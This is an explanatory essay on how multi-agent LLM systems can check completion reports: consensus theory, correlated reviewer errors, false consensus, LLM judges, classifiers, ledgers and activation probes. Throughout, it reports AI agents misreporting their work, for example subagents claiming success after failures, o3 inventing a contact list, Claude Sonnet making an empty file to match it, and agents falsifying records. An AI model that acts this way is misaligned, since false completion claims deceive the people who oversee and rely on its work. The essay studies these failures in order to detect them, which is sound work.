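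Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, give the modern definition. Each participant proposes a value and later decides on one. A participant is "correct" if it follows the protocol. The definition has three parts:

- **Termination:** every correct participant eventually decides.
- **Agreement:** no two correct participants decide on different values.
- **Validity:** the decision is admissible given what the correct participants proposed.

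Termination and agreement are easy to achieve without validity, because every participant can decide "done" every time. Validity rules this out by tying the decision to the proposals. In a common version called strong validity, if all correct participants propose the same value, they must decide on it.

Civit and colleagues formalize validity as a function from the correct participants' proposals to the set of admissible decisions. The contents of the storage system are not an input to that function. Suppose a file is missing from storage, but four agents read the same mistaken status file, propose "backed up" and follow the protocol. Strong validity then requires them to decide "backed up", and deciding "missing", the correct answer, would violate the protocol.

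Even if a subagent that submits a false report counts as faulty, a fault-tolerant protocol cannot correct the report when that subagent is the only source of information about the twelfth database. The subagent is like a commanding general whose order the others pass on. If the commander is a traitor, the protocol guarantees only that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about hardware. A faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and the protocol can only make every processor use the same value. They recommend several separate devices for important inputs, such as more than one radar, which helps as long as the devices do not share a fault.

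### Attaching proof to a proposal

*Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced a partial remedy called external validity. Each participant proposes a value v with a proof π. The application supplies a test Q(v, π), known to everyone, and an honest participant may decide on v only if its proof passes.

This is an improvement because the proof can matter more than what the participants initially believed. Even when every honest participant starts with the value 0, the group may decide on 1 if there is a valid proof for 1. A dishonest participant can also supply the winning value if its proof passes the test.

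What we can learn from a decision then depends on Q. Cachin and colleagues give a digital signature as the typical proof. If Q checks that the subagent signed the statement "database 12 is backed up", the decision establishes who made the claim. If Q checks for a receipt from the storage service with the file's size, the decision is evidence that the service held such a file when it issued the receipt. But Q examines only the value and its proof, so an old receipt would pass unless Q also checked the date, and a new one would pass even if someone had since deleted the file.

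The bound from the two-worlds argument applies to proofs as well as to ordinary messages. If agents can produce a proof just as easily when no backup exists as when one does, the proof is not evidence of a backup.

### Knowledge and shared belief

When every agent in a team accepts a report, it is tempting to say that the team "knows" the work is done. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define knowledge more strictly. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the processor would have the same view. The actual situation is always one of these, so anything the processor knows must be true:

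K_i φ → φ,

where K_i φ means that processor i knows fact φ. By this definition, a coordinator that would receive the same messages without a backup does not know that the backup exists, even when it does. Its announcement may be correct, but only because the backup happened to work.

Halpern and Moses also distinguish several kinds of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who could see all the members' views together would know it. It has common knowledge if everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact must be true for a group to know it in either sense.

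Messages can give a team knowledge about the report without giving it knowledge about the backup. After a broadcast and a round of acknowledgments, every agent may know that the twelfth subagent reported success and that the others received the report. Further acknowledgments can add more levels of this knowledge, although Halpern and Moses prove that messages cannot create full common knowledge if delivery is not guaranteed. However many levels they add, the agents are still only confirming that a subagent wrote "success".

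A false belief can last indefinitely. Halpern and Moses call a set of beliefs internally knowledge consistent if the processors never receive information from within the system that contradicts the assumption that their beliefs are knowledge. More exactly, the beliefs must all be true in some subset of the possible runs, and every history a processor could have must occur somewhere in that subset.

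Halpern and Moses use the idea for harmless simplifications, such as treating messages as though they arrived simultaneously, but it also fits the backup tool that returns "success" without writing a file. If no agent ever looks in storage, each agent's history could have occurred in one of the runs in which every reported backup exists, so no agent will see anything that contradicts its belief that the backups exist. The problem may not surface until someone first tries to restore the database. Months without a complaint are therefore weak evidence that the backups exist if nobody has tried to use one.

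### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar problem decades before language-model agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered how to move a file safely from computer A to computer B. A program reads the file from A's disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to disk. A perfectly reliable network would prevent lost packets, but a disk could still return bad data, software could still make a copying error, and either computer could still crash.

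Their solution is to check the result after the transfer. The program on B reads the file back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short value that almost certainly changes if the data change. It sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match. Otherwise, it can start again.

Programmers using a network at M.I.T. left out this last step. The network verified a checksum each time data traveled from one gateway computer to the next, and the programmers assumed that this made the whole transfer reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand to find the errors.

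Every link in that network could pass its check because the damage happened between links. Similarly, a subagent can receive a timeout error and write "success". The system can deliver the error to the subagent and the report to the coordinator without changing a character, but the error is lost inside the subagent.

Saltzer and colleagues make a related point about acknowledgments in the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The sender received an acknowledgment when a message reached the target computer, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the target had acted on the message. They argue that the sender really needs a reply of "I did it" or "I didn't" from the target application itself.

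A completion report looks like that reply, but it is not enough when the target is a language model. A programmer can make an ordinary program send "I did it" only after the action has succeeded, whereas a language model can write the same sentence no matter what happened before. The file transfer is therefore a better analogy for agents, because the program reads the disk before it reports success.

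Saltzer and colleagues treat reliability at the lower levels of a network as a way to improve performance, not as a substitute for the final check. If a network loses one message in 100, a file that needs 100 messages has only a 37% chance of arriving intact on the first try, so many transfers would fail the final check and have to be retried. Good coordination helps agents in the same way. It reduces the number of forgotten or duplicated tasks, so the final check finds fewer failures.

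### Protocols that demand evidence

A protocol can, however, refuse any report that comes without evidence. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, iCORE. It keeps linked records of what the agents did, what work remains and who is responsible for it, and which evidence supports each change. An agent can submit its work as finished, but the work counts as accepted only after it passes validation. The job can end successfully only when accepted work covers every required part.

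The auditing system seems to help. It raised task performance by 15.1 percentage points in a controlled setting and 31.0 points in runs with real language models, compared with a setup that had the same information but did not intervene.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every claim in the initial record is justified and every update follows the rules, all later claims are justified too. "Justified" here means that the evidence passed the validators supplied by the application. They acknowledge that whether the task was done correctly still depends on how good those validators are. Under the same rules and division of labor, the claim that the missing backup succeeded counts as justified if the validator accepts the backup tool's "success" message, but fails if the validator requires a fresh listing of the files in storage.

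The protocol still matters because it makes a particular agent responsible for getting the evidence and prevents the job from closing without it. Otherwise, perhaps nobody would look. But the evidence, such as a storage listing, is what distinguishes a real backup from a missing one, and it would do so even if the agents had no protocol. Without such evidence, the only basis for believing the backup exists is that the agents said so, even if they followed the protocol.

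The exception is a fact that the coordinating software controls. In Heng's budget experiment, each team of three agents had a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four of five. When the software that executed the commands kept the count and refused the 21st, no team went over. That count is reliable because every command has to pass through the software that keeps it. A coordinator has no such control over an outside storage service, so it has to query the service to check whether the file is there.

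## Why agreement among several agents can be wrong

Developers often have several agents review a report in the hope of catching errors that one reviewer would miss. This works well if the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers check the false report that the twelfth backup succeeded, and each has a 30% chance of missing the error. If one objection is enough to reject the report, the report passes only when all three miss the error, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If the majority decides, the report passes when at least two miss the error, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time.

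Rejecting a report whenever one reviewer objects also rejects more true reports than a majority vote does. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 10% of true reports, the coordinator rejects 27% of them when one objection is enough, but only 3% when the majority decides.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows when adding voters improves a majority decision between two answers. If voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. With nine independent reviewers who each miss 30% of false reports, the majority misses only 10%. But if each reviewer misses 60%, the majority misses 73%, so adding such reviewers makes the result worse.

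Independence means that one reviewer's mistake tells us nothing about whether the others made it too. This is hard to achieve when the reviewers read the same summary or run on the same model. To see the effect, let m be the chance that one reviewer misses the error, and let c be the chance that the reviewers share a single draw, so that they all miss it or all catch it. Otherwise they err independently. For n reviewers,

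P(all n miss the error) = cm + (1 − c)mⁿ.

With m = 0.3, c = 0.6 and n = 3, this is 0.18 + 0.011, or about 19%.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.6 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss the error | 2.7% | 19.1% | 30% |
| A majority misses it | 21.6% | 26.6% | 30% |

At c = 1, three reviewers catch no more errors than one. At c = 0.6, extra reviewers still add little, because the term cm doesn't depend on the number of reviewers, n. Even 100 reviewers would all miss the error 18% of the time.

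In this model, c is also the correlation ρ between any two reviewers' errors. Researchers often convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much independent information as 1.4 uncorrelated reviewers, but this figure does not directly predict how accurate their vote will be.

### When a unanimous vote is a warning

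Shared errors also change how much we can infer from a large majority. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each agent is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 10%, a shared failure such as faulty evidence raises each agent's error rate, to 90% in one version of the model. If the agents err independently within each condition, we can calculate how often the majority is wrong at each vote margin.

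| Vote | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5–4 | 21% |
| 6–3 | 4% |
| 7–2 | 6% |
| 8–1 | 12% |
| 9–0 | 24% |

A unanimous vote is the least reliable result in the table, and only slightly more reliable than a single agent, which is wrong 27% of the time. Under normal conditions, all nine agents are right only 13% of the time, because one or two usually make a mistake, but during a shared failure, all nine are wrong 39% of the time.

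The usual practice of sending only close votes for an extra check can therefore do worse than checking the same number of votes at random. In this version of the model, Krishnamaneni found that checking close votes left 9.98% of decisions wrong, compared with 9.41% for random checks. When the error rate during shared failures was 80%, checking close votes did better, leaving 7.93% wrong compared with 9.06%. The better choice depends on how badly a shared failure misleads the agents, which a developer would have to measure.

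### Several reviewers, one source

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. It describes a structural pathway, in which agents with the same model, training or prompts make the same mistake, and a dynamic pathway, in which agents move toward what the others seem to think. Agents can also reach the same wrong conclusion because they read the same faulty evidence, even if their models differ and they never see one another's answers.

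Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated the effect of shared evidence from that of a shared model. An agent proposed an action on a simulated computer system, such as restarting a job or changing access rights, and two reviews had to approve it. The first review always used data from the same upstream source as the agent. The researchers varied the model and data source of the second. The table shows how often both reviews approved an unsafe action.

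| Second review | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model cut them by about 11. A majority vote of three reviews from the same model on the same data was no better than a single review, and the system carried out an unsafe action in 33% of all cases either way.

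An independent source helped most when the shared data were out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions when both read the shared data, but 7.3% when one read the independent copy. When every source was degraded, they still approved 41.4% of them.

These rates come from small reviewer models and depend on the faults that Zheng and colleagues built into the simulation. The benefit of a separate source also disappeared in a test on questions about financial tables, where one reviewer rejected every answer and the other did slightly worse with the correct table than with the corrupted one. A reviewer has to be able to interpret independent evidence to benefit from it.

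Agents sometimes agree that a task is complete when their only evidence is the report under review. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark with separate roles for doing and checking work, some verifiers repeated the other agent's claim of completion without comparing it with the requirements.

A reader can also mistake copies of one report for several sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this by giving models false claims about invented people. The models could label each claim true, false or unsure. Phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies, and all of them after three reports in different words. Gemini took account of a note that the copies came from one source, but the two models the researchers ran locally ignored it.

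Other models may be less easily persuaded than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions to some extent. But agents that pass on a completion report usually rephrase it, and the different wording persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro every time.

### An invented list and a doubtful account

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 then asked Claude Sonnet to find the list. Claude Sonnet made an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that no such list existed. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed.

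The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, because all the agents relied on the same misleading file.

Two agents can confirm each other even when they know their source may be compromised. Doug and Mira took part in the same two-week study as Ash, the agent that claimed to have deleted an email. A researcher emailed both from his own address, posing as their owner, Andy. He claimed an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy".

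Both agents refused, and they were right, because the email was a trick. But to confirm their judgment, they asked Andy on Discord, the channel that the email had called into question. The account replied that it was still Andy, and both agents treated this as proof. They then discussed the case, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy".

A thief in control of the account would have sent the same reply, so the reply gave no evidence of who controlled it. The agents' agreement added no evidence because both trusted the same account. To find out, one of them would have needed another way to reach Andy, or a person they could trust outside the two platforms.

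### Different models, same mistakes

The structural pathway exists because models from different companies are less independent than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, with more answer options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to all of the study's more than 350 models, but it comes from the smaller set.

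More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but the reviewers may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a backup exists, two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer, so their agreement is less reliable the more often they are wrong about the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap for models that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91–93% of 400 cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

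A group of judges can be strongly correlated and still accurate. The majority of these three judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for ten less correlated but much weaker judges. The danger is that someone counts three matching verdicts as three independent confirmations.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. They agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that they would have been right on 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

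Only a small part of this shortfall came from hard questions that everyone tends to get wrong. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. Whether a backup file exists is less open to interpretation.

A group can also be wrong even when one of its members has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

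Reviewers can also miss the same obvious defects. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models 24 evidence files with four kinds of planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw device output. Both models accepted all 24 files. A simple program written to check for those four kinds of defect rejected every file, though it would not have detected any other kind.

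### Agreeing because others agree

In the dynamic pathway, agents see one another's answers and can switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models factual questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it then saw three scripted agents give the same wrong answer and had to answer again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer in 8% of these cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%. A single scripted agent changed only 0% to 10% of answers.

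Ni and Zou also looked in the models' internal activity for the country in the question, which nobody in the conversation had named. In three of the four models, agents that switched answers still represented the original country, such as Spain, clearly more often than an unrelated one. When the researchers hid the agent's first answer, this was true of all four. They call this "silent dissent", though they do not claim that the model still believes its first answer. A coordinator that counts only the final votes would see full agreement, even though part of the reasoning for another answer was still present in the model.

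When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its first answer, it adopted the wrong answer in 89% of cases instead of 8%. Seeing its own answer seems to have protected this model from pressure. This supports blind voting, one of the measures Reid and colleagues recommend, in which each agent gives its first answer without seeing the others'.

Agents also change their answers without influence from other agents, so a study of conformity needs a comparison without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included one, using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 exam questions on which the copies disagreed. Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when merely asked to reconsider. Of those that kept their answers, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer when they could see the group's answers.

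Of these 960 switches, 349 changed a wrong answer to a right one, 295 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The number of other agents that were right mattered most. Hao and colleagues controlled this number in a separate test, in which the agent saw four answers from peers.

| Correct answers among the four peers | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
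| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A lone correct agent therefore had little influence. In the backup example, that agent could be the one reviewer that looked in storage while the other three relied on the status file. It might have more influence than the agents in the experiment because it could show the others a file listing, but only if they treat the listing as stronger evidence than three matching opinions.

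### Invented walls on a street map

Agents can reach a bad agreement without pressure from a majority. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different halves of the information needed for a puzzle and compared their result with that of one agent that had all of it. In one task, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route across a seven-by-seven street map. Agent 1 could see one-way streets but no walls, while Agent 2 could see the walls as well.

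Early in the conversation, Agent 2 listed eight walls but put six of them in the wrong place because it had swapped rows and columns. For example, it reported a wall at (1,3) that was actually at (3,1). The other two walls were at (1,1) and (3,3), where swapping the numbers makes no difference, so anyone who checked only those two would have found no error.

Agent 1 corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. The two agents then planned a route around those walls, and Agent 1 checked it step by step against the false map. This check could not reveal that the route avoided open streets or that a real wall might block it.

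Agent 1's own map showed no walls, so it could not use that map to check the list. It could still have asked Agent 2 to copy out its map row by row, which might have exposed the swap. A second opinion on the route had little value until one of the agents rechecked the original map.

Sun and colleagues found similar problems across 32 tasks and 11 models. They checked each conversation for four things: whether claims came from information one of the agents had, whether the agents asked each other specific questions, whether they combined both halves of the information, and whether the receiving agent worked through the answer again. In 67% of failed attempts, at least two were missing. An automated judge did the checking, and its agreement with human experts was moderate to substantial.

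Adding instructions for all four steps closed about 38% of the gap between the pair and the single agent, with a margin of error of 14 points. Some of the loss therefore came from behavior that a prompt can change. The puzzles were artificial, so the gain could be different in ordinary work.

### When additional agents help

Groups do sometimes outperform individuals. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's own panel was right 72% of the time on its main dataset, compared with about 67.5% for its average member, but it hardly improved on the best member's 71.8%. A panel is therefore useful when you don't know which judge is best. If you have enough trusted examples to identify the best judge, using it alone may be just as accurate and much cheaper.

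Adding models to a group helps most when they fail on different cases from the models already in it. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. A group of three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, was more accurate, at 93.3%, even though it had less independent information. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

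Debate can also improve individual answers. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents that disagreed were right 45.9% of the time after reading one another's reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all the questions was 77.35% accurate in both conditions, and debate used 57% more tokens. The agents were copies of one model working from the same question, so they had no private observations to exchange.

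Agents that hold different information have more to gain from talking. Sun and colleagues found that two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on scheduling and similar puzzles than a single copy with all the information, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models were exceptions, and both were among the stronger ones tested.

In a simulation, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) kept the number of reports at 16 and varied how many original observations they came from. When all 16 came from one observation, a program that treated them as independent was far too confident. As the number of observations rose to 16, its estimates improved and the excess confidence disappeared.

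An outside test can give reviewers similar protection. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues note that models asked to correct themselves without new information often fail to improve and can get worse, while supplying feedback or independent questions helps. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves that majority voting loses its advantage as errors become correlated, but that agents reviewing one another's work can keep it if they have a complete and deterministic check, such as running a program against tests that cover every requirement. The proof also assumes that the reviewers err independently once they have the result of that check. For many tasks, no complete check exists.

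## Checking reports against the state of the world

A check on a completion report can examine the agent's account, the transcript behind it, the model's internal activity, or the environment the task was meant to change. A check can find only errors that leave a trace in what it examines. The table shows this for two versions of the failed twelfth backup.

| What the check reads | The backup times out, and the subagent reports success | The tool returns "success" but writes no file | Main cost |
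|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Rarely finds the error | Rarely finds the error | One model call or less |
| The transcript | Can find the timeout message | Finds nothing wrong | Storing and reading long logs |
| The model's internal activity | May detect a mismatch between report and run | Probably finds nothing, since the agent has no reason for doubt | Access to the model's internals, and labeled runs for training |
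| The storage system | Finds that the file is missing | Finds that the file is missing | Access rights, and a separate test for each kind of task |

### Judging from the agent's account

The easiest check to set up is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on about 300 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, split roughly equally among false successes, real successes and honest failures. For each run, each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which together gave the run a suspicion score.

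The judges worked under five prompts. In three, they saw the whole transcript, the transcript without the agent's closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool outputs. In the other two, they had to go through a checklist of completion criteria or examine the run turn by turn.

Advani measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

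| Judge | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which the agent had not seen. None of them scored above 0.63 with it.

Advani attributes this to judges rewarding confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Advani also paired failed runs, one where the agent claimed success and one where it admitted failure, and the judges were more suspicious of the honest agent in 70–82% of pairs. A developer who used such a judge to grade training runs would therefore reward false reports over honest ones.

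Wording is probably not the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor. It slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

The same judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, where agents report through a status field, but this result is hard to interpret because the sample contained only failed runs, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. A perfect judge of completion would rate all of them equally incomplete and score 0.5.

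Advani did not test newer judges, and later results from other settings are better. Xu and colleagues restricted agents' tools, then gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the task, the files and the full transcript, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.84. The agents' failures often left an error message in the transcript, which may have made them easier to spot than a wrong entry in an airline database. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, a fresh judge looked at the final camera images and recognized 70.2% of the failures of Anthropic's Claude Code. That judge looked at the environment, so its success doesn't show that newer models are better at judging an agent's account.

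### A simple classifier as a filter

Advani also trained small text classifiers, which outperformed the judges. The classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn from labeled examples which of them accompany false success. A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Suppose a human reviewer has time to check 10% of all runs. The 10% that the classifier ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, while the best judge's top 10% contained 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

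The two percentages are less comparable than they look. For any method,

share of runs flagged × share of flags that are correct = share of runs that are false successes × share of those found.

The classifier flagged 10% of its sample and half of those flags were correct, so correct flags made up 5% of the sample. Since these were 72% of the false successes, false successes must have made up about 7% of the sample, as they do in the full data. The judge also flagged 10% of its sample, and 58% of its flags were correct, so correct flags made up 5.8%. If that is only 13% of the false successes, they made up about 45% of the judge's sample, and even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the sample could have found no more than 22% of them. But if the judge made errors at the same rates on the classifier's sample, it would still find only roughly 15% of the false successes, far below the classifier's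 72%.

The classifier is weaker on unfamiliar work. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the training and test runs could come from the same tasks, and 0.83 when all the test tasks were new. The 72% probably comes from the easier test, because an AUROC of 0.83 would make it hard to reach. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to about 0.8. Labeling those examples requires finding out what really happened in each run, so the classifier still depends on earlier checks of the environment.

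Confident wording can also fool the classifier. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in 20–25% of cases. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the environment directly where more is at stake.

A check on messages can also trace where a claim came from. Xie and colleagues built one that stopped a planted falsehood from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. For the twelfth backup, such a check would trace the claim to the subagent that wrote "success", but it would not show whether the file exists.

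### Linking claims to the transcript

A reviewer with the full transcript can compare each claim with what the agent did, but has to find the few relevant lines in a long log. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that builds a map from claims to evidence while a coding agent works:

1. The tool copies the transcript unchanged and uses fixed rules to turn it into a list of messages, tool calls and results.
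2. A language model groups these records into units, such as a command and its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting files or running tests.
3. The model draws labeled links between the units. A command "produces" a file, a test checks the file, and the test result "supports" a claim.

The reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original records. In one of the two case studies, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. In its final status, the agent reported one passing test run. The map showed that the first tests had covered only the function's main behavior. The agent later looked up how similar functions handle missing nodes, patched its own function and added a test for that case. The reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the claim.

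For the backups, such a map should link "all 12 backed up" to 11 successful commands and one timeout. But only the first step follows fixed rules. After that, the model can group records wrongly or draw a link that isn't there, and the two case studies don't measure how often this happens.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) reports results for a similar task, in which an agent compared each of 2,335 claims about news, climate and science with a packet of evidence. The agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that the evidence contradicted or did not clearly support (89%), but also 295 of the 900 supported ones (33%). If only 7% of claims of success were false, a lower bound suggested by tau2-bench, about five in six flags would be false alarms at these error rates. Completion reports may be easier to check than scientific claims, but a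 busy reviewer could not investigate that many false alarms for long.

A shorter record is quicker to read but loses details. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), language models condensed transcripts into ledgers that later reviewers could check against many rules. The ledgers kept 40% to 78% of the identifiers in the sample, depending on the method. A ledger that records a timeout but not the database involved would be of little use to the backup coordinator. Agents have sometimes falsified such records, so a log written by the surrounding software is better evidence than one the agent keeps.

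### Search agents that stop too early

A transcript check can also show which parts of a task an agent never verified. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. It used 215 questions with at least three separate conditions each, such as one asking for a singer who meets several biographical criteria. The paper uses the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent treats such a question as solved although some condition is unresolved or violated.

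A language model read each transcript step by step. For every candidate answer and condition, it recorded whether the search results confirmed the condition, refuted it or left it unknown. It separately recorded whether the agent affirmed the condition, denied it or never addressed it. Comparing the two records reveals four patterns, several of which can appear in a single run.

| Pattern | What the search results show | What the agent does |
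|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirms that the condition holds |
| Overlooked refutation | The condition fails | Does not reject the answer on that ground |
| Premature exit | Unknown | Never addresses the condition |
| Stagnation | Unknown, with nothing new in the last three steps | Repeats similar searches, then stops |

An answer counts as underverified if the evidence leaves at least one condition unsupported. The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. In 19.1% of cases, the answer was correct but underverified. A test of the final answer alone would count these as complete successes. Human reviewers agreed with the model's detection of underverified answers 93% of the time.

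Ko and colleagues then showed agents the running record of evidence during the search. For an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to search for longer reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The record seems to help agents abandon a wrong candidate answer, whereas extra time mostly helps them confirm the one they have. Tongyi DeepResearch hardly benefited, with underverified answers falling by less than one percentage point.

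### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers that later layers use. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular pattern in these numbers. Xu and colleagues built one to predict whether an agent's report will overstate what the agent did.

Let h_t be the model's activity at one layer just before it writes step t, and let T be the final step, in which it writes the report. The probe joins three parts into one list:

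z = [h_1 ; a weighted average of the two or three steps before the report ; h_T].

The first part reflects the original task, the second the recent work and the third the moment before the report. The risk score is

risk = σ(w · z + b),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labeled runs. It can also calculate a score during the run by treating the current step as the last one.

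Three small open models produced unfaithful reports in 940 of 3,210 runs. The probe had a higher AUROC than the best LLM judge for each model.

| Model | Best LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.84 | 0.93 |

When the risk rises above 0.5, the system asks the agent to review its evidence and correct its account, both during the run and before the final report. With a neutral prompt, this cut unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma. Prompting the agents to be honest reduced these rates to 33.1% and 37.7% without the probe, and to 9.8% and 14.0% with it. The average reduction across all prompts and both models was 40.6 percentage points.

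These are large gains, but the comparison does not include an agent that reviews every report without a probe, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from detecting risky runs and how much from asking for a review. The data also make detection easier, because every unfaithful report came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, while many of the faithful ones came from tasks with working tools. The probe may partly be detecting failed tasks rather than false reports, though that is still useful.

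This method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It also needs new labeled examples for new kinds of tasks, and results from three small models don't show that it works on the largest ones.

### State checks

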